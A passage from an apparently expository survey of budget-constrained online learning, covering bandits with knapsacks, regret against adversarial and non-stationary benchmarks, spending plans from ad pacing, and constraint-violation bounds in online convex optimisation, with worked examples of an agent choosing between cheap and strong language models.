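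No fixed distribution over actions, with or without a budget, can earn more than the single action that would earn the most over the whole period if money were unlimited. Suppose an agent takes that action with probability ρ in each round and skips the round otherwise. Its average cost never exceeds B/T in any round, however costs change, and it earns a fraction ρ of the action's original total. An agent that does nearly as well as this strategy therefore collects nearly a fraction ρ of the benchmark's reward.

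*Approximately Stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) shows that no algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than ρ when ρ is constant. The proof divides the rounds into many batches, and the agent can't tell which batch will hold the valuable rewards, so it has to keep money back in all of them. With a budget of half the rounds, the best guaranteed ratio is therefore 2, which is worse than the 5/4 in the two-phase example.

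Celli and colleagues also solved a problem that Immorlica and colleagues had left open. LagrangeBwK needed different settings for stochastic and adversarial conditions, so an operator had to decide beforehand which to expect. The algorithm of Celli and colleagues uses the same settings for both. Its price learner can choose any price from 0 to 1/ρ, which in the running example is at most one solved task per 30 cents. When rewards and costs come from a fixed distribution, regret is of order √T. When they change arbitrarily, the agent still gets the fraction ρ. Researchers call this a best-of-both-worlds guarantee because the agent doesn't need to know which conditions it faces.

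The stochastic and adversarial guarantees both follow from one result, which Fikioris and Tardos state for a simplified version of the algorithm. Whatever the conditions, the agent has small regret compared with any fixed mixture of actions whose average cost is at most B/T in every round. In the stochastic setting, the best mixture from the linear program stays within this limit, so the agent has small regret against the full benchmark. In the adversarial setting, the best mixture may exceed the limit in some rounds, but the diluted action never does. The result also shows how a weaker benchmark can restore sublinear regret when conditions change. Braverman and colleagues use a benchmark that includes only strategies whose spending stays close to a plan.

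### The choice of benchmark

All these ratios compare the agent with the best fixed distribution. The best dynamic policy, which can change its strategy over time, is harder to match. In the spend-or-save example, if the late rounds earn 1, that policy saves the whole budget for the second half and collects 500, while the best fixed distribution collects 375. Against this benchmark, the agent does best by spending 333 units early, and the ratio rises from 5/4 to 3/2.

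With a small budget the gap can be much larger. Immorlica and colleagues consider T/B phases in which acting earns nothing except in one phase, where it earns 1 in every round. With T = 10,000 rounds and a budget of B = 50, there are 200 phases. The best changing strategy acts only in the right phase and collects 50. The agent's best plan is to try one action at the start of each phase and continue only if it earns something. Its budget covers trials in only a quarter of the phases, and each trial leaves less to spend in the right one. It collects about 6.4 on average, so the ratio is nearly 8. In general, the ratio is at least T/B² whenever B is below √T, a lower bound of 4 here.

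The best fixed distribution does even worse than the agent in this example. It cannot concentrate its spending on one phase, and if each phase is equally likely to be the right one, it collects only about 1.5 on average. The agent collects four times as much, but still falls far short of the other benchmark.

Immorlica and colleagues also considered a benchmark that repeats the best single action forever. Against this benchmark, the ratio can be as large as the number of actions, K, up to a constant factor. An agent can match this ratio by picking one action at random and repeating it.

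An agent that sees rewards and costs before it chooses can do better against changing strategies, though the best possible guarantee is not always known. In online budgeted allocation, items arrive one at a time, and an algorithm sees what each advertiser would pay for an item before assigning it. Assigning each item to the advertiser that will pay the most within its remaining budget secures at least half of the best total in hindsight. Researchers had conjectured that a randomised algorithm could secure 1 − 1/e, about 63%. Panigrahi (2026), in *The Competitive Ratio of Online Budgeted Allocation is Strictly Smaller than 1-1/e*, proved that none can. The best possible fraction lies strictly between 1/2 and 1 − 1/e.

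### When conditions change only a little

Most services fall somewhere between perfectly stable and completely unpredictable. *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (Liu, Jiang and Li, 2022) expresses regret in terms of how much conditions change, using two measures. The first, V, adds up the changes in average rewards and costs from each round to the next. The second, W, adds up how far each round's averages are from the averages for the whole period, with cost differences converted into rewards according to how much reward an extra unit of budget would earn.

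When there is no budget, V alone is enough to bound regret. Liu and colleagues use another spend-or-save example to show why a budget changes this. The budget covers half the rounds, and acting earns 1 per round in the first half and either 1 + Δ or 1 − Δ in the second. Conditions change only once, so V is just Δ, but every rule has a regret of at least TΔ/4 in one of the two cases. For 1,000 rounds and Δ = 0.1, that is 25. W is TΔ/2, or 50 here, and it grows with the number of rounds, as this minimum regret does, while V stays at Δ.

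Their algorithm estimates rewards and costs from recent rounds only and solves the linear program again each round. When the budget grows in proportion to T, its regret against the best changing strategy is, with constants and logarithms left out, at most

√(KT) + (K · V · T²)^(1/3) + W.

The three terms are the losses from learning under stable conditions, from tracking changes, and from spending evenly when it would be better to spend more money in some periods than in others. Suppose the strong model's success rate in the running example falls from 95% to 85% halfway through the month. Then V is 0.1 and W is 500, since the rate is always five percentage points from its average. The terms come to about 170, 310 and 500 tasks, compared with a benchmark of roughly 7,000. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the terms in V and W in the worst case. Their algorithm has to know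 V in advance to decide how many recent rounds to use, but it does not need to know W.

Celli and colleagues obtain a similar bound without such knowledge. They allow each round's distribution to differ from a fixed reference distribution, and regret grows by at most (3 + 3/ρ) times the total difference. This covers a stable service with occasional disturbances, such as traffic spikes or fraudulent clicks. In the running example the multiplier is 8. If 100 of the 10,000 tasks came from an entirely different distribution, the guarantee would weaken by up to 800 solved tasks, compared with the best policy for the reference distribution.

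These bounds become useless when conditions differ greatly in most rounds. Fikioris and Tardos let conditions swing in every round, provided the swings are limited in size. They object that earlier best-of-both-worlds guarantees drop to the adversarial level as soon as conditions are not perfectly stable. Let σᵣ be the lowest average reward of an action divided by its highest over the period, taking the worst case over all actions, and let σ꜀ be the same for costs. Both are 1 when nothing changes and can fall to 0 when anything may happen. The simplified algorithm guarantees the fraction

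ρ + σᵣ · max(0, σ꜀ − ρ)

of the best fixed distribution's reward, again less a term of order √T.

Suppose the most expensive call could cost $1 and the allowance is 5 cents per task, so ρ is 0.05. If no model's cost ever more than doubles and success rates never fall below 80% of their highest level, the guaranteed fraction is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.41, compared with 0.05 under the fully adversarial guarantee. The agent does not need to know either σ. The 0.41 guarantee also holds when each round's conditions depend on the agent's earlier actions, which matters if other bidders or an attacker can react to the agent.

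When costs vary so much that σ꜀ is no larger than ρ, the formula gives only ρ. Fikioris and Tardos improve on this when costs drift slowly, by restarting the algorithm at regular intervals and giving each interval its share of the budget. The restarts help because the agent no longer has to plan at all times for the highest cost of the whole period.

### What a guaranteed fraction is worth

These guarantees may not reassure an operator. An agent guaranteed to achieve 60% of the ideal could still leave 2,800 of 7,000 tasks unsolved, and the guessing algorithm's 11% guarantee would hardly justify running the agent. No operator would accept either figure as a forecast of normal performance.

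These guarantees are minimums, however, and they hold even when every forecast has failed. An agent that follows a stochastic rule may have no guaranteed minimum when conditions don't match the rule's assumptions. In the two-phase example, an agent that saves everything because last month ended with a rush collects nothing if the rush does not come, while the cautious split still secures 200 out of 250. Best-of-both-worlds algorithms also weaken the objection, because under stable conditions their regret is of the same order in T as that of algorithms designed only for those conditions.

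Liu and colleagues compared their algorithm with the more cautious LagrangeBwK in two simulations of 10,000 rounds, each with one abrupt change halfway. LagrangeBwK earned slightly less in both, even though they gave it the exact value of the benchmark. They suggest that it is too conservative when conditions are not truly adversarial. An algorithm designed for stable conditions did about as well as theirs in the simulation with one resource, but it adapted too slowly and did badly in the one with two. Both simulations used artificial problems, so we can't tell from them how much less LagrangeBwK would earn in a real service.

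The guaranteed minimum can also be higher when opponents have limited resources. *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (2026) studies a bidder that paces its budget while the other bidders collude to win as many auctions as possible. If the bidder holds a share s of all the money, it wins at least sT − 3√T of the T auctions, whatever the others do. With half the money and 10,000 auctions, that is at least 4,700 wins.

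For an agent that calls language models, the weak point of the guarantee is the definition of ρ. The operator doesn't have to forecast rewards, but must know the number of tasks and the highest possible cost of a call. In the running example, if a very long answer could cost $6, ρ falls from 0.6 to 0.05 and the guaranteed fraction falls from 60% to 5%, even if such an answer never occurs. If the operator limits the length of each answer so that no call can cost more than $1, the guaranteed fraction rises to 30%.

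## Following a spending plan set in advance

The worst-case guarantees are low because they assume that nobody knows when money will be worth most, but operators often have some idea. For example, a developer may expect routine fixes until a product launch and difficult changes after it. A spending plan turns such a forecast into an allowance Bₜ for each round t, and the allowances add up to the budget B.

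Suppose that in the running example the first 5,000 tasks are short fixes, of which the cheap model solves 85% and the strong one 95%. The last 5,000 are difficult changes, of which the cheap model solves 10% and the strong one 80%. The best use of the $3,000 is to call the cheap model on every fix and the strong one on every difficult change, which solves 8,250 tasks. An agent that aims for 30 cents per task throughout spends $1,500 on the fixes, where the strong model helps little. It can then afford the strong model on only 3,000 of the difficult changes, so it solves 6,900 tasks. A plan that allows 10 cents per task in the first half and 50 cents in the second would bring the total back to 8,250.

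### How the plan guides the price

The agent does not have to spend exactly Bₜ in round t, because only the total budget binds it. The plan works through the price, whose update rule becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − Bₜ)).

This rule changes the earlier one only by replacing B/T with Bₜ, so the price now rises when the agent spends faster than planned. In the example, at any price between 0.25 and 1.6 solved tasks per dollar, the agent chooses the cheap model for fixes and the strong one for difficult changes. Each call then costs exactly its allowance, so the price stays constant. Under the old rule, the price would fall to 0.25 during the fixes and rise to 1.6 during the difficult changes, even though a dollar is worth the same to the agent all month.

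The agent can still react to surprises. If a difficult change turns up among the early fixes, the agent calls the strong model. The price then rises a little, and the agent can recover the money later.

### Regret against strategies that keep to the plan

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints*, proved that such a plan makes sublinear regret possible even when rewards and costs change arbitrarily. They compare the agent only with strategies whose expected cost stays within the allowance in every round. The regret is then at most

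Õ(√T / ρ_min),

where ρ_min is the smallest allowance in the plan, as a fraction of the highest possible cost of one action.

The factor 1/ρ_min arises because the agent may run out of money early. If it has spent x units more than planned when its money runs out, the allowances for the remaining rounds add up to x. Each allowance is at least ρ_min, so up to x/ρ_min rounds may remain, and the agent earns nothing in them. The price must therefore be able to rise as high as 1/ρ_min to deter overspending.

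In the example, ρ_min is 10/50 = 0.2 and √T/ρ_min is 500 tasks, but the full bound has large constants. For an agent that sees rewards and costs before it chooses, one term is (8 + 8/ρ_min)·√(2T ln(T/δ)), where δ controls how often the bound may fail. If the bound may fail one time in ten, this term alone is about 23,700 tasks, more than twice the 10,000 in the example. With ten million tasks, it falls to about 9% of the total. For a workload of ordinary size, the theorem shows how regret grows but gives no useful limit on its amount.

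A plan that allots almost nothing to some rounds, such as those at night, makes 1/ρ_min very large. Stradi and colleagues offer a variant for such plans, with regret Õ(T^(3/4)). It replaces ρ_min with the average allowance divided by T^(1/4), and cuts every allowance by a fraction 1/T^(1/4). With 10,000 tasks, T^(1/4) is 10, so the agent aims to spend 90% of each allowance and holds the rest in reserve against running out. If only about √T rounds have tiny allowances, the agent can skip them and keep the better bound.

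The strength of the benchmark depends on when the agent sees rewards and costs. If it sees them before choosing, the benchmark may use a different strategy in every round. If it sees them afterwards, the benchmark is a single fixed distribution that must stay within every allowance. The bound then has the same form even with bandit feedback, but this benchmark can be weak. A fixed mixture of the two models that costs at most 10 cents per fix also costs at most 10 cents per difficult change. The best such mixture calls the cheap model every time and solves 4,750 tasks, far below 8,250.

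An operator can avoid this problem by letting the agent choose among rules instead of models. A rule such as "use the cheap model for fixes and the strong model for difficult changes" then counts as one action, and its cost matches the plan in both halves. Someone has to think of the rule first, and the agent must be able to tell the two kinds of task apart.

### Two ways to measure distance from a plan

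A good strategy will rarely match the plan in every round. Stradi and colleagues allow for this by adding up the amounts by which a strategy exceeds its allowances and increasing the regret bound by that total divided by ρ_min. This penalty is too large for small shifts in timing. Suppose the plan allows half a unit per round and a strategy spends one unit every second round. Its running total is never more than half a unit away from the plan, but it exceeds its allowance by half a unit in half of all rounds, so the penalty grows in proportion to T and the guarantee is lost.

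Two better measures start from that running total. Let Gₜ be what a strategy has spent by the end of round t minus what the plan allows up to then. The earth mover's distance adds up the sizes of these gaps over all rounds:

M = Σₜ |Gₜ|

The name comes from the work of moving earth from one pile to another, which is the amount moved times the distance. Here the earth is money and the distance is the number of rounds. The second measure, called the Kolmogorov distance after a statistical test, is the largest gap:

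D = maxₜ |Gₜ|

The table compares three patterns with an even plan of ½ per round. Each exceeds its allowances by the same total of 2 units.

| Spending in eight rounds | Gap after each round | M | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | ½, 0, ½, 0, ½, 0, ½, 0 | 2 | ½ |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | ½, 1, ½, 0, ½, 1, ½, 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | ½, 1, 1½, 2, 1½, 1, ½, 0 | 8 | 2 |

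Over T rounds, the alternating pattern has M = T/4, while D stays at ½. A strategy that spends everything in the first half has M of about T²/8 and D = T/4.

### Strategies close to even spending

Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints*, used the earth mover's distance to define a benchmark. From a list of F strategies, it takes the best one whose spending lies within distance M of a pattern that never exceeds B/T in any round. Their algorithm, LagrangianEMD, has regret of order

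√(T log F) + √M

with full feedback. Bandit feedback multiplies the first term by √K for K actions.

The proof relies on the price moving slowly. If the price changes by at most η per round, and a strategy spends a dollar k rounds earlier than planned, the price it pays is within ηk of the price in the planned round. Over the whole period, the strategy's total charge is therefore within ηM of the charge for a strategy that spends evenly. A smaller η reduces this difference, but the price then reacts more slowly when the agent overspends. Setting η to about 1/√M, or 1/√T if M is smaller than T, balances the two effects and produces the √M term.

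One application resembles a monthly budget with daily limits. Divide the T rounds into windows of w rounds, and let the benchmark use the best fixed distribution in each window, provided that no window exceeds its share of the budget. Braverman and colleagues prove a regret bound of

Õ(T/√w + √(wT))

against this benchmark, and show that no algorithm can do better beyond logarithmic factors. The first term is large for short windows, because the best distribution can change many times and the agent has to learn it anew each time. The second is large for long windows, because the benchmark can move money further within them.

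The sum is smallest when w is about √T. For 10,000 tasks, that means windows of 100 tasks, and each term is 1,000, again ignoring constant factors. At 14 tasks an hour, a window that size lasts about seven hours. Daily limits would mean windows of about 333 tasks, and the terms would be roughly 550 and 1,800.

To prove that the second term is unavoidable, they let the reward for spending follow a random walk, which is as likely to rise as to fall at each step. A dollar kept for later is then worth the same on average as a dollar spent now, so the agent gains nothing by waiting or hurrying. The benchmark still gains because it uses hindsight to pick the better half of every window.

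### The largest gap sets the limit

In the 2025 result, the upper bound grew with √M while the general lower bound was only of order M/T. For the alternating pattern these are √T and a constant, so it was unclear which of them was right. In October 2026 Braverman and colleagues settled the question with the largest gap, D. Against F strategies whose running totals stay within D of a given plan, they achieve regret of order

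D√(log F) + √(T log F),

and if the agent sees rewards and costs before it chooses, the second term disappears. The plan can be uneven, and the operator does not need to know which strategies will stay close to it. The algorithm can drop a strategy from the comparison once its gap exceeds D.

The new measure, D, is never much worse than the old one, √M. Spending changes by at most one unit per round, so a gap of D takes at least D rounds to build up, and M is therefore at least about D²/2. D can also be much smaller than √M. For example, a strategy that alternates between 100 rounds of spending and 100 rounds of saving has D = 50 against an even plan, but over 10,000 rounds its M is 250,000, so √M is 500.

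The largest gap also shows how much a badly timed plan can matter. Suppose the difficult changes in the example start and end 500 tasks, or about a day and a half, earlier than planned. If a strategy calls the strong model on all of them, its spending gets as much as $200 ahead of the plan. That is the price of 400 strong calls, so D is 400.

### Red and blue balls

In the first section's example, red and blue balls alternate, and the agent may take half of them in total, including fractions of a ball. Its regret can stay constant because it sees each ball's value before deciding how much of it to take. The two strategies it is compared with, taking every red ball and taking every blue ball, both stay within half a ball of the even plan.

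The usual method charges the agent for departing from the plan. Braverman and colleagues instead compare both its reward and its spending with the same mixture of the two rivals. In each round, the algorithm treats the choice of a fraction as a game against an imaginary opponent. The opponent picks a mixture, with weight ½ + z on red and ½ − z on blue, and a price v. The score is

(regret against the mixture) + v × (agent's spending − mixture's spending) − v²/2 − z²,

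with regret and spending counted from the start. The agent chooses the fraction that makes the highest score the opponent can reach as low as possible.

If the agent knew the opponent's mixture, it could take the same fraction as the mixture does. Neither its regret nor the difference in spending would then change in that round, and the score would stay the same. A standard minimax theorem says that, in a game of this form, the agent loses nothing by having to choose first. The highest possible score starts at zero and therefore never rises above it. Once all the balls have passed, suppose that the opponent puts all its weight on red, so z = ½, and picks its best price. The score is then

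(regret against red) + ½ × (difference in spending)² − ¼ ≤ 0,

so the regret against red is at most ¼, however many balls there were. The same holds for blue.

In the game's solution, the agent runs further ahead of the even spending plan when a ball is more valuable. After a blue ball, its total spending should exceed the plan by the ball's value, or come as close to that as the ball allows. After a red ball, it should aim to exceed the plan by the ball's value plus an adjustment, which is half of red's lead over blue so far, limited to between −½ and ½.

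In an example with 400 balls, red balls are worth 0 and blue ones 1 for the first 200, and the values are reversed for the last 200. The agent takes half of the first red ball and then every blue ball until the values switch. It then takes half of the next red ball and all the remaining red ones. It uses exactly its allotted 200 balls and collects a total value of 199.5, while either rival collects 100.

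If the balls come in alternating blocks of D red and D blue, the agent can run D copies of the rule, one for the first ball of every block, one for the second, and so on. Its total regret is then at most D/4.

An agent that calls language models keeps little of this advantage. It learns a call's value only after making it, which brings back the √T term. It also can't make a fraction of a call. If it instead chooses calls at random in the right proportions, chance adds another error of up to order √T, and would do so even if the agent knew the values in advance.

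Braverman and colleagues found the two-colour method themselves, but the general algorithms and their analysis came from long exchanges with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The researchers then checked both.

### Why spend-or-save falls outside

The lower bound on regret in terms of D comes from the spend-or-save problem. It applies to any two spending patterns that have the same total but whose running totals differ by D at some point. Spending earns ½ per unit up to that point and either 0 or 1 per unit afterwards. Braverman and colleagues show that every rule then has regret of at least D/4 in one of the two cases, even if it is given each round's reward before spending. Repeating the problem in log F successive windows raises the bound to order D√(log F), which matches the algorithm's regret bound.

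In the earlier example with 1,000 rounds and a budget of 500, the strategy that acts throughout the first half is 250 units ahead of even spending at the midpoint, so D/4 is 62.5, which equals the minimum regret found in that example. M is about 125,000 and √M is about 354, more than the 250 that the strategy earns. D/4 and √M both grow in proportion to T, so neither result gives sublinear regret against this strategy.

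The new guarantees avoid the dilemma by leaving such strategies out of the benchmark. If the benchmark includes only even spending, it earns 125 when the late rounds are worthless and 375 when they are worth 1 each. An agent that spends evenly earns the same amounts, so it has no regret, but in the first case it collects only half of the available 250. The cautious split from the previous section collects at least 200 in both cases, yet it has a regret of 75 against even spending when the late rounds are worth 1 each.

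A wrong plan can do more damage. Suppose the operator in the running example wrongly expects the difficult changes to come first and plans 50 cents per task for the first half and 10 cents for the second. The best strategy under this plan calls the strong model on every fix and on a fifth of the difficult changes. It solves 5,550 tasks, 1,350 fewer than even spending would. An agent that matches this strategy has zero regret, so the operator cannot detect a bad plan by measuring regret against it.

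The results also differ in their other assumptions. The 2026 algorithms need full feedback, while the 2025 result works with bandit feedback but requires a limit on reward per unit of budget used. Returning a stored answer breaks that limit because it can solve a task using almost none of the budget. Stradi and colleagues require neither full feedback nor this limit, but the regret in their result grows with 1/ρ_min.

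### How advertising platforms build plans

Stradi and colleagues took the idea from advertising, where platforms such as Meta and Google supply advertisers with predicted spending plans. The use of such plans in advertising predates the theory. *Real Time Bid Optimization with Smooth Budget Delivery in Online Advertising* (2013) describes a system that sets the share of page views to bid on in each time slot, using forecasts of how many views will arrive and how many bids will win. *Smart Pacing for Effective Online Ad Campaign Optimization* (2015) tested its method with a plan that spread spending evenly over 96 slots of 15 minutes, and measured how far actual spending differed from the plan.

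In the basic method Chen describes, the platform forecasts how many suitable page views will arrive in each slot and divides the budget in proportion. A controller then adjusts bids to follow the plan. Overestimating the remaining traffic leaves money unspent when the campaign ends, and underestimating it makes the campaign spend too fast early on. The controller cannot correct either error because it only tracks the target, so Chen advises updating the forecast and rebuilding the plan during the campaign. He also warns that planning by traffic alone works poorly when equally busy periods differ in value. In the running example, a plan based only on the number of tasks would be the even plan, which solves 6,900 tasks.

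A plan can also come from past data. Balseiro, Kumar and colleagues (2023) show in *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* that one past example for each round is enough, such as last week's record of the same hour. Earlier work had needed on the order of T log T examples per round. Their method finds the single price at which the budget would have just lasted through the old record, and the plan is what the agent would have spent in each round at that price. The regret is of order √(T log T), plus a term proportional to the total difference between the old conditions and the new ones.

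Reusing last week's price instead of last week's spending plan can fail completely. Balseiro and colleagues give an example in which the budget covers half of the opportunities. Last week, slightly more than half of them were worth a little over 1 and the rest slightly less than 1, so last week's price is just above 1. This week every opportunity is worth slightly less than 1, so an agent that keeps the old price buys nothing. An agent that follows the old plan sees that it is underspending, lowers its price and starts to buy.

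### What an agent's operator would need

An operator who wants to build such a plan needs to know how many tasks of each kind arrive in each period, how much each model costs on each kind and how often it succeeds. The method of Balseiro and colleagues requires past records that include the reward and cost of every action that was available. An advertiser can reconstruct these from past auctions, but an agent's log contains results only for the models the agent called.

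The operator could fill the gap with paid audits like the ones Lee and Wong propose. In the running example, trying 500 old tasks on both models would cost $300, a tenth of the monthly budget. Spread over 30 days, that is about 17 tasks a day, which leaves each day's success rates uncertain by up to 12 percentage points. Grouping tasks by type or week would give steadier figures. The operator should take the costs from bills, since agents forecast their own costs poorly.

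Delayed cost information can also cause overspending. Chen describes advertisers who pay only when someone clicks, some time after the ad appears. A controller that doesn't account for the delay undercounts spending, raises its bids and overspends once the clicks arrive. An agent that starts long jobs and learns their cost at the end faces the same problem. Chen suggests having the controller update less often or adding an estimate of pending charges to its recorded spending. For an agent, the second option means counting the expected cost of every unfinished job as already spent.

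## Allowing small overruns and bounding their total

Under the limits discussed so far, an agent had to stop when it used up its budget, but many limits are looser. A wireless transmitter may raise its power to get one message through, as long as its average power stays below a threshold. A firm with a credit line can overspend by $40 one day and underspend by $40 the next. Under such a limit, the agent does not have to predict every cost exactly, and theorists study how large its total overrun can become. If the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average overrun per round shrinks to zero.

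### What no rule can guarantee

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, asked whether an agent can meet an average limit and also earn as much as the best fixed mixture of actions that meets it in hindsight. When conditions are adversarial, it generally can't. Their counterexample has two actions, here called fast and slow, and two kinds of round:

| | Quiet round | Busy round |
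| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | earns 1, uses 1 less than allowed | earns 1, uses 1 more than allowed |
| Slow | earns 0, uses 1 less than allowed | earns −1, uses 1 less than allowed |

If half the rounds turn out busy, always choosing fast meets the limit exactly, because the savings cancel the overruns. The benchmark then earns 1 per round.

An opponent who decides which rounds are busy can keep the agent from matching this. The opponent makes rounds busy while the agent's overall share of fast choices is above three quarters, then makes an equal number of rounds quiet. Each busy stretch must end, because an agent that kept choosing fast that often in busy rounds would break the limit. When the quiet stretch ends, half of all rounds have been busy. The agent had chosen fast in at most three quarters of the rounds up to the end of the busy stretch, and those rounds are at least half of the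 total. Even if it chooses fast in every quiet round that follows, its overall share is at most 7/8, and so is its average reward. The opponent can repeat this cycle forever, and regret is at least T/8 at the end of each cycle.

Mannor and colleagues also showed that an agent can guarantee a reward set by a curve. This is the highest convex curve (one that never bulges upwards) that stays on or below a plot of the benchmark's reward against the share of busy rounds. In the long run the agent can earn at least the height of this curve, and with a single limit no strategy can guarantee more. In the example, the curve is a straight line from 1, when no rounds are busy, to 0, when all are, so with half the rounds busy the agent can guarantee an average of ½ per round.

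The difficulty arises only when costs change. In the running example calls always cost 10 and 50 cents, so a mixture that averages 30 cents over the month has an expected cost of 30 cents in every round, and an agent can match the best such mixture however the success rates move. (Costs are fixed in the spend-or-save problem too, but its benchmark may spend everything early and then stop. A fixed mixture can't do that under an average limit.)

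### Benchmarks that respect the limit in every round

The usual response is to use a weaker benchmark. *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2016) restates the impossibility result for a broader class of problems, then compares the agent only with choices that stay within the limit in every round.

This makes the benchmark much weaker. In the fast-and-slow example, such a mixture can choose fast at most half of the time, or it would overrun in busy rounds. With half the rounds busy, it earns ¼ per round, compared with 1 for the original benchmark. That is less than the ½ that the agent can guarantee, so low regret against this benchmark is a weak result.

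*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses a benchmark between these two, which must meet the budget over every window of K consecutive rounds but may shift spending within a window. Sublinear regret is possible if K becomes negligible compared with T, but impossible again if K = T. The counterexample suggests why. To hold back an agent that chooses fast nearly all the time, the opponent needs busy stretches that grow in proportion to the time elapsed. These stretches eventually become longer than any short window, and always choosing fast then exceeds the window's budget.

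Random costs make the round-by-round condition stricter. Suppose a strong call costs 50 cents on average but 80 cents on some tasks. A mixture that stays within 30 cents even on those tasks can call the strong model only two sevenths of the time, so it solves 6,143 tasks instead of 7,000. The agent can do better if costs come from a fixed distribution. For that case, *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) compares the agent with choices that meet the limit on average, and obtains regret of order √T with an overrun of order √T·log T.

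Slater's condition, which they avoid, requires an action that stays below the limit by some fixed margin. Earlier overrun bounds for random limits were inversely proportional to this margin. An agent that may skip tasks has a margin equal to its whole 30-cent allowance, because skipping costs nothing. If it must answer every request and its cheapest model costs 29 cents, the margin is one cent, and the earlier bounds are thirty times as large.

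### Signed and positive-part violation

The first section gave three measures of overrun. Terminal violation counts savings as negative, so they cancel overruns, while hard violation adds up only the overruns. Budget violation lies between the two. The table covers ten tasks from the running example, each with an allowance of 30 cents. All amounts are in cents.

| Task | Model | Over or under | Signed total | Positive-part total | Drawn from reserve |
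| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | cheap | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | cheap | −20 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | strong | +20 | −20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | cheap | −20 | −40 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | strong | +20 | −20 | 40 | 20 |
| 6 | strong | +20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 7 | strong | +20 | +20 | 80 | 60 |
| 8 | cheap | −20 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 9 | cheap | −20 | −20 | 80 | 20 |
| 10 | strong | +20 | 0 | 100 | 40 |

The agent ends exactly on budget, so its signed violation is zero, but its positive-part violation is $1. The last column shows how much of a reserve is in use if savings refill it. That amount peaks at 60 cents, which is the budget violation.

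One large overrun can do more harm than several small ones with the same total. *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2018) therefore bounds the sum of the squared overruns, counting steps under the limit as zero. Five overruns of 20 cents and one of $1 both total $1, but the single overrun counts five times as much when squared.

### A penalty that grows with the overrun

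Most of these results belong to online convex optimisation. In each round the agent picks a point from a convex set and then learns how its loss and overspend depend on the choice. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as the set of mixtures of models does. In the running example without skipping, the agent chooses the share p of tasks that go to the strong model. The loss is the negative of the reward, −(0.5 + 0.4p), and the overspend is 0.4p − 0.2 dollars per task.

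Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, combine the two into a surrogate loss, a single function that the agent minimises in place of the true loss. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent acts on its current choice and learns the loss and the overspend.
2. It adds any overspend to a running total V and ignores savings.
3. It computes a price w that grows exponentially with V.
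4. It moves its choice a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss plus w times the positive part of the overspend.

Let G be the fastest rate at which the loss or the overspend can change with the choice, and D the largest distance between two choices. With Q = V/(2GD), the price is

w = (1 / 2√T) · exp(Q / 2√T).

The proof is short. Divide all losses and overspends by 2GD, and let Φ = exp(Q/2√T) − 1. The penalties that the agent has paid add up to at least Φ, while the benchmark has paid none, because it respects the limit in every round. The standard bound for learning by small steps says that the agent's surrogate loss exceeds the benchmark's by at most √T·(1 + w), so

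Φ + regret ≤ √T·(1 + w).

The slope of an exponential is proportional to its height, which here means w = (Φ + 1)/(2√T). Substituting this gives

Φ/2 + regret ≤ √T + ½.

Regret is therefore at most √T + ½. An agent that overspends might beat the benchmark, which would make its regret negative, but never by more than T/2. So Φ is at most slightly more than T, and Q is at most about 2√T·ln T. In the original units, the theorem of Sinha and Vaze reads

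regret ≤ 2GD(√T + 1) and positive-part violation ≤ 4GD·√T·ln(2(1 + 2T)).

With a unit of 50 cents and 10,000 rounds, √T units are $50 and √T·ln T units are about $460. The constants make the guarantee much weaker. In the running example, G is 0.4 and D is 1, so regret is at most 81 tasks, but the overrun could reach $1,696, nearly as much as the $2,000 overrun from calling the strong model every time. With a million tasks and a budget of $300,000, the guaranteed maximum overrun is about 8% of the budget.

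The large constant reflects how the rule behaves as well as a weakness of the proof. The price starts at 0.005 solved tasks per dollar and reaches the correct value of 1 only when V is 160·ln 200, or $848. By then the agent has made about 4,200 strong calls in a row. Under stable conditions, the simpler price rule from the second section overspends by only $100 before its price reaches the correct value.

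### How small can the overrun be?

The method above responds only to the total overrun, but each limit also shows which choices to avoid. Vaze and Sinha (2025) use this information in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*. After every step, their algorithm moves to the nearest choice that would have respected every limit so far. In the running example with fixed costs, the first round shows that p must be at most ½, so the agent overspends by at most 20 cents over the whole month.

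If there is only one number to choose, the total overrun stays bounded by a constant even when the limits change. The allowed interval can only shrink, each overrun requires it to shrink further, and it can't lose more than its whole length. With two or more numbers to choose, limits can cut many thin slices from the allowed set. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) proved in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* that a rule with √T regret can still limit the total overrun to 4GD·T^(1/3) in two dimensions, because each overrun reduces either the perimeter or the area of the allowed set by at least a minimum amount. Researchers had widely believed that any rule with √T regret would have an overrun of order √T in two or more dimensions. The running example has two dimensions once skipping is an option, and its bound is about $125.

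They also conjectured that the overrun in two dimensions might be constant. Later in 2026, the same researchers ruled this out in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* by constructing a sequence of limits on which the algorithm overruns by at least order T^((d−1)/(2d)) in d dimensions. This is T^(1/4) for d = 2 and approaches √T as d grows. The result applies only to this algorithm, and a much better rule may exist, because the best known lower bound for rules in general is only of order √d and does not grow with T, according to Balasundaram and colleagues.

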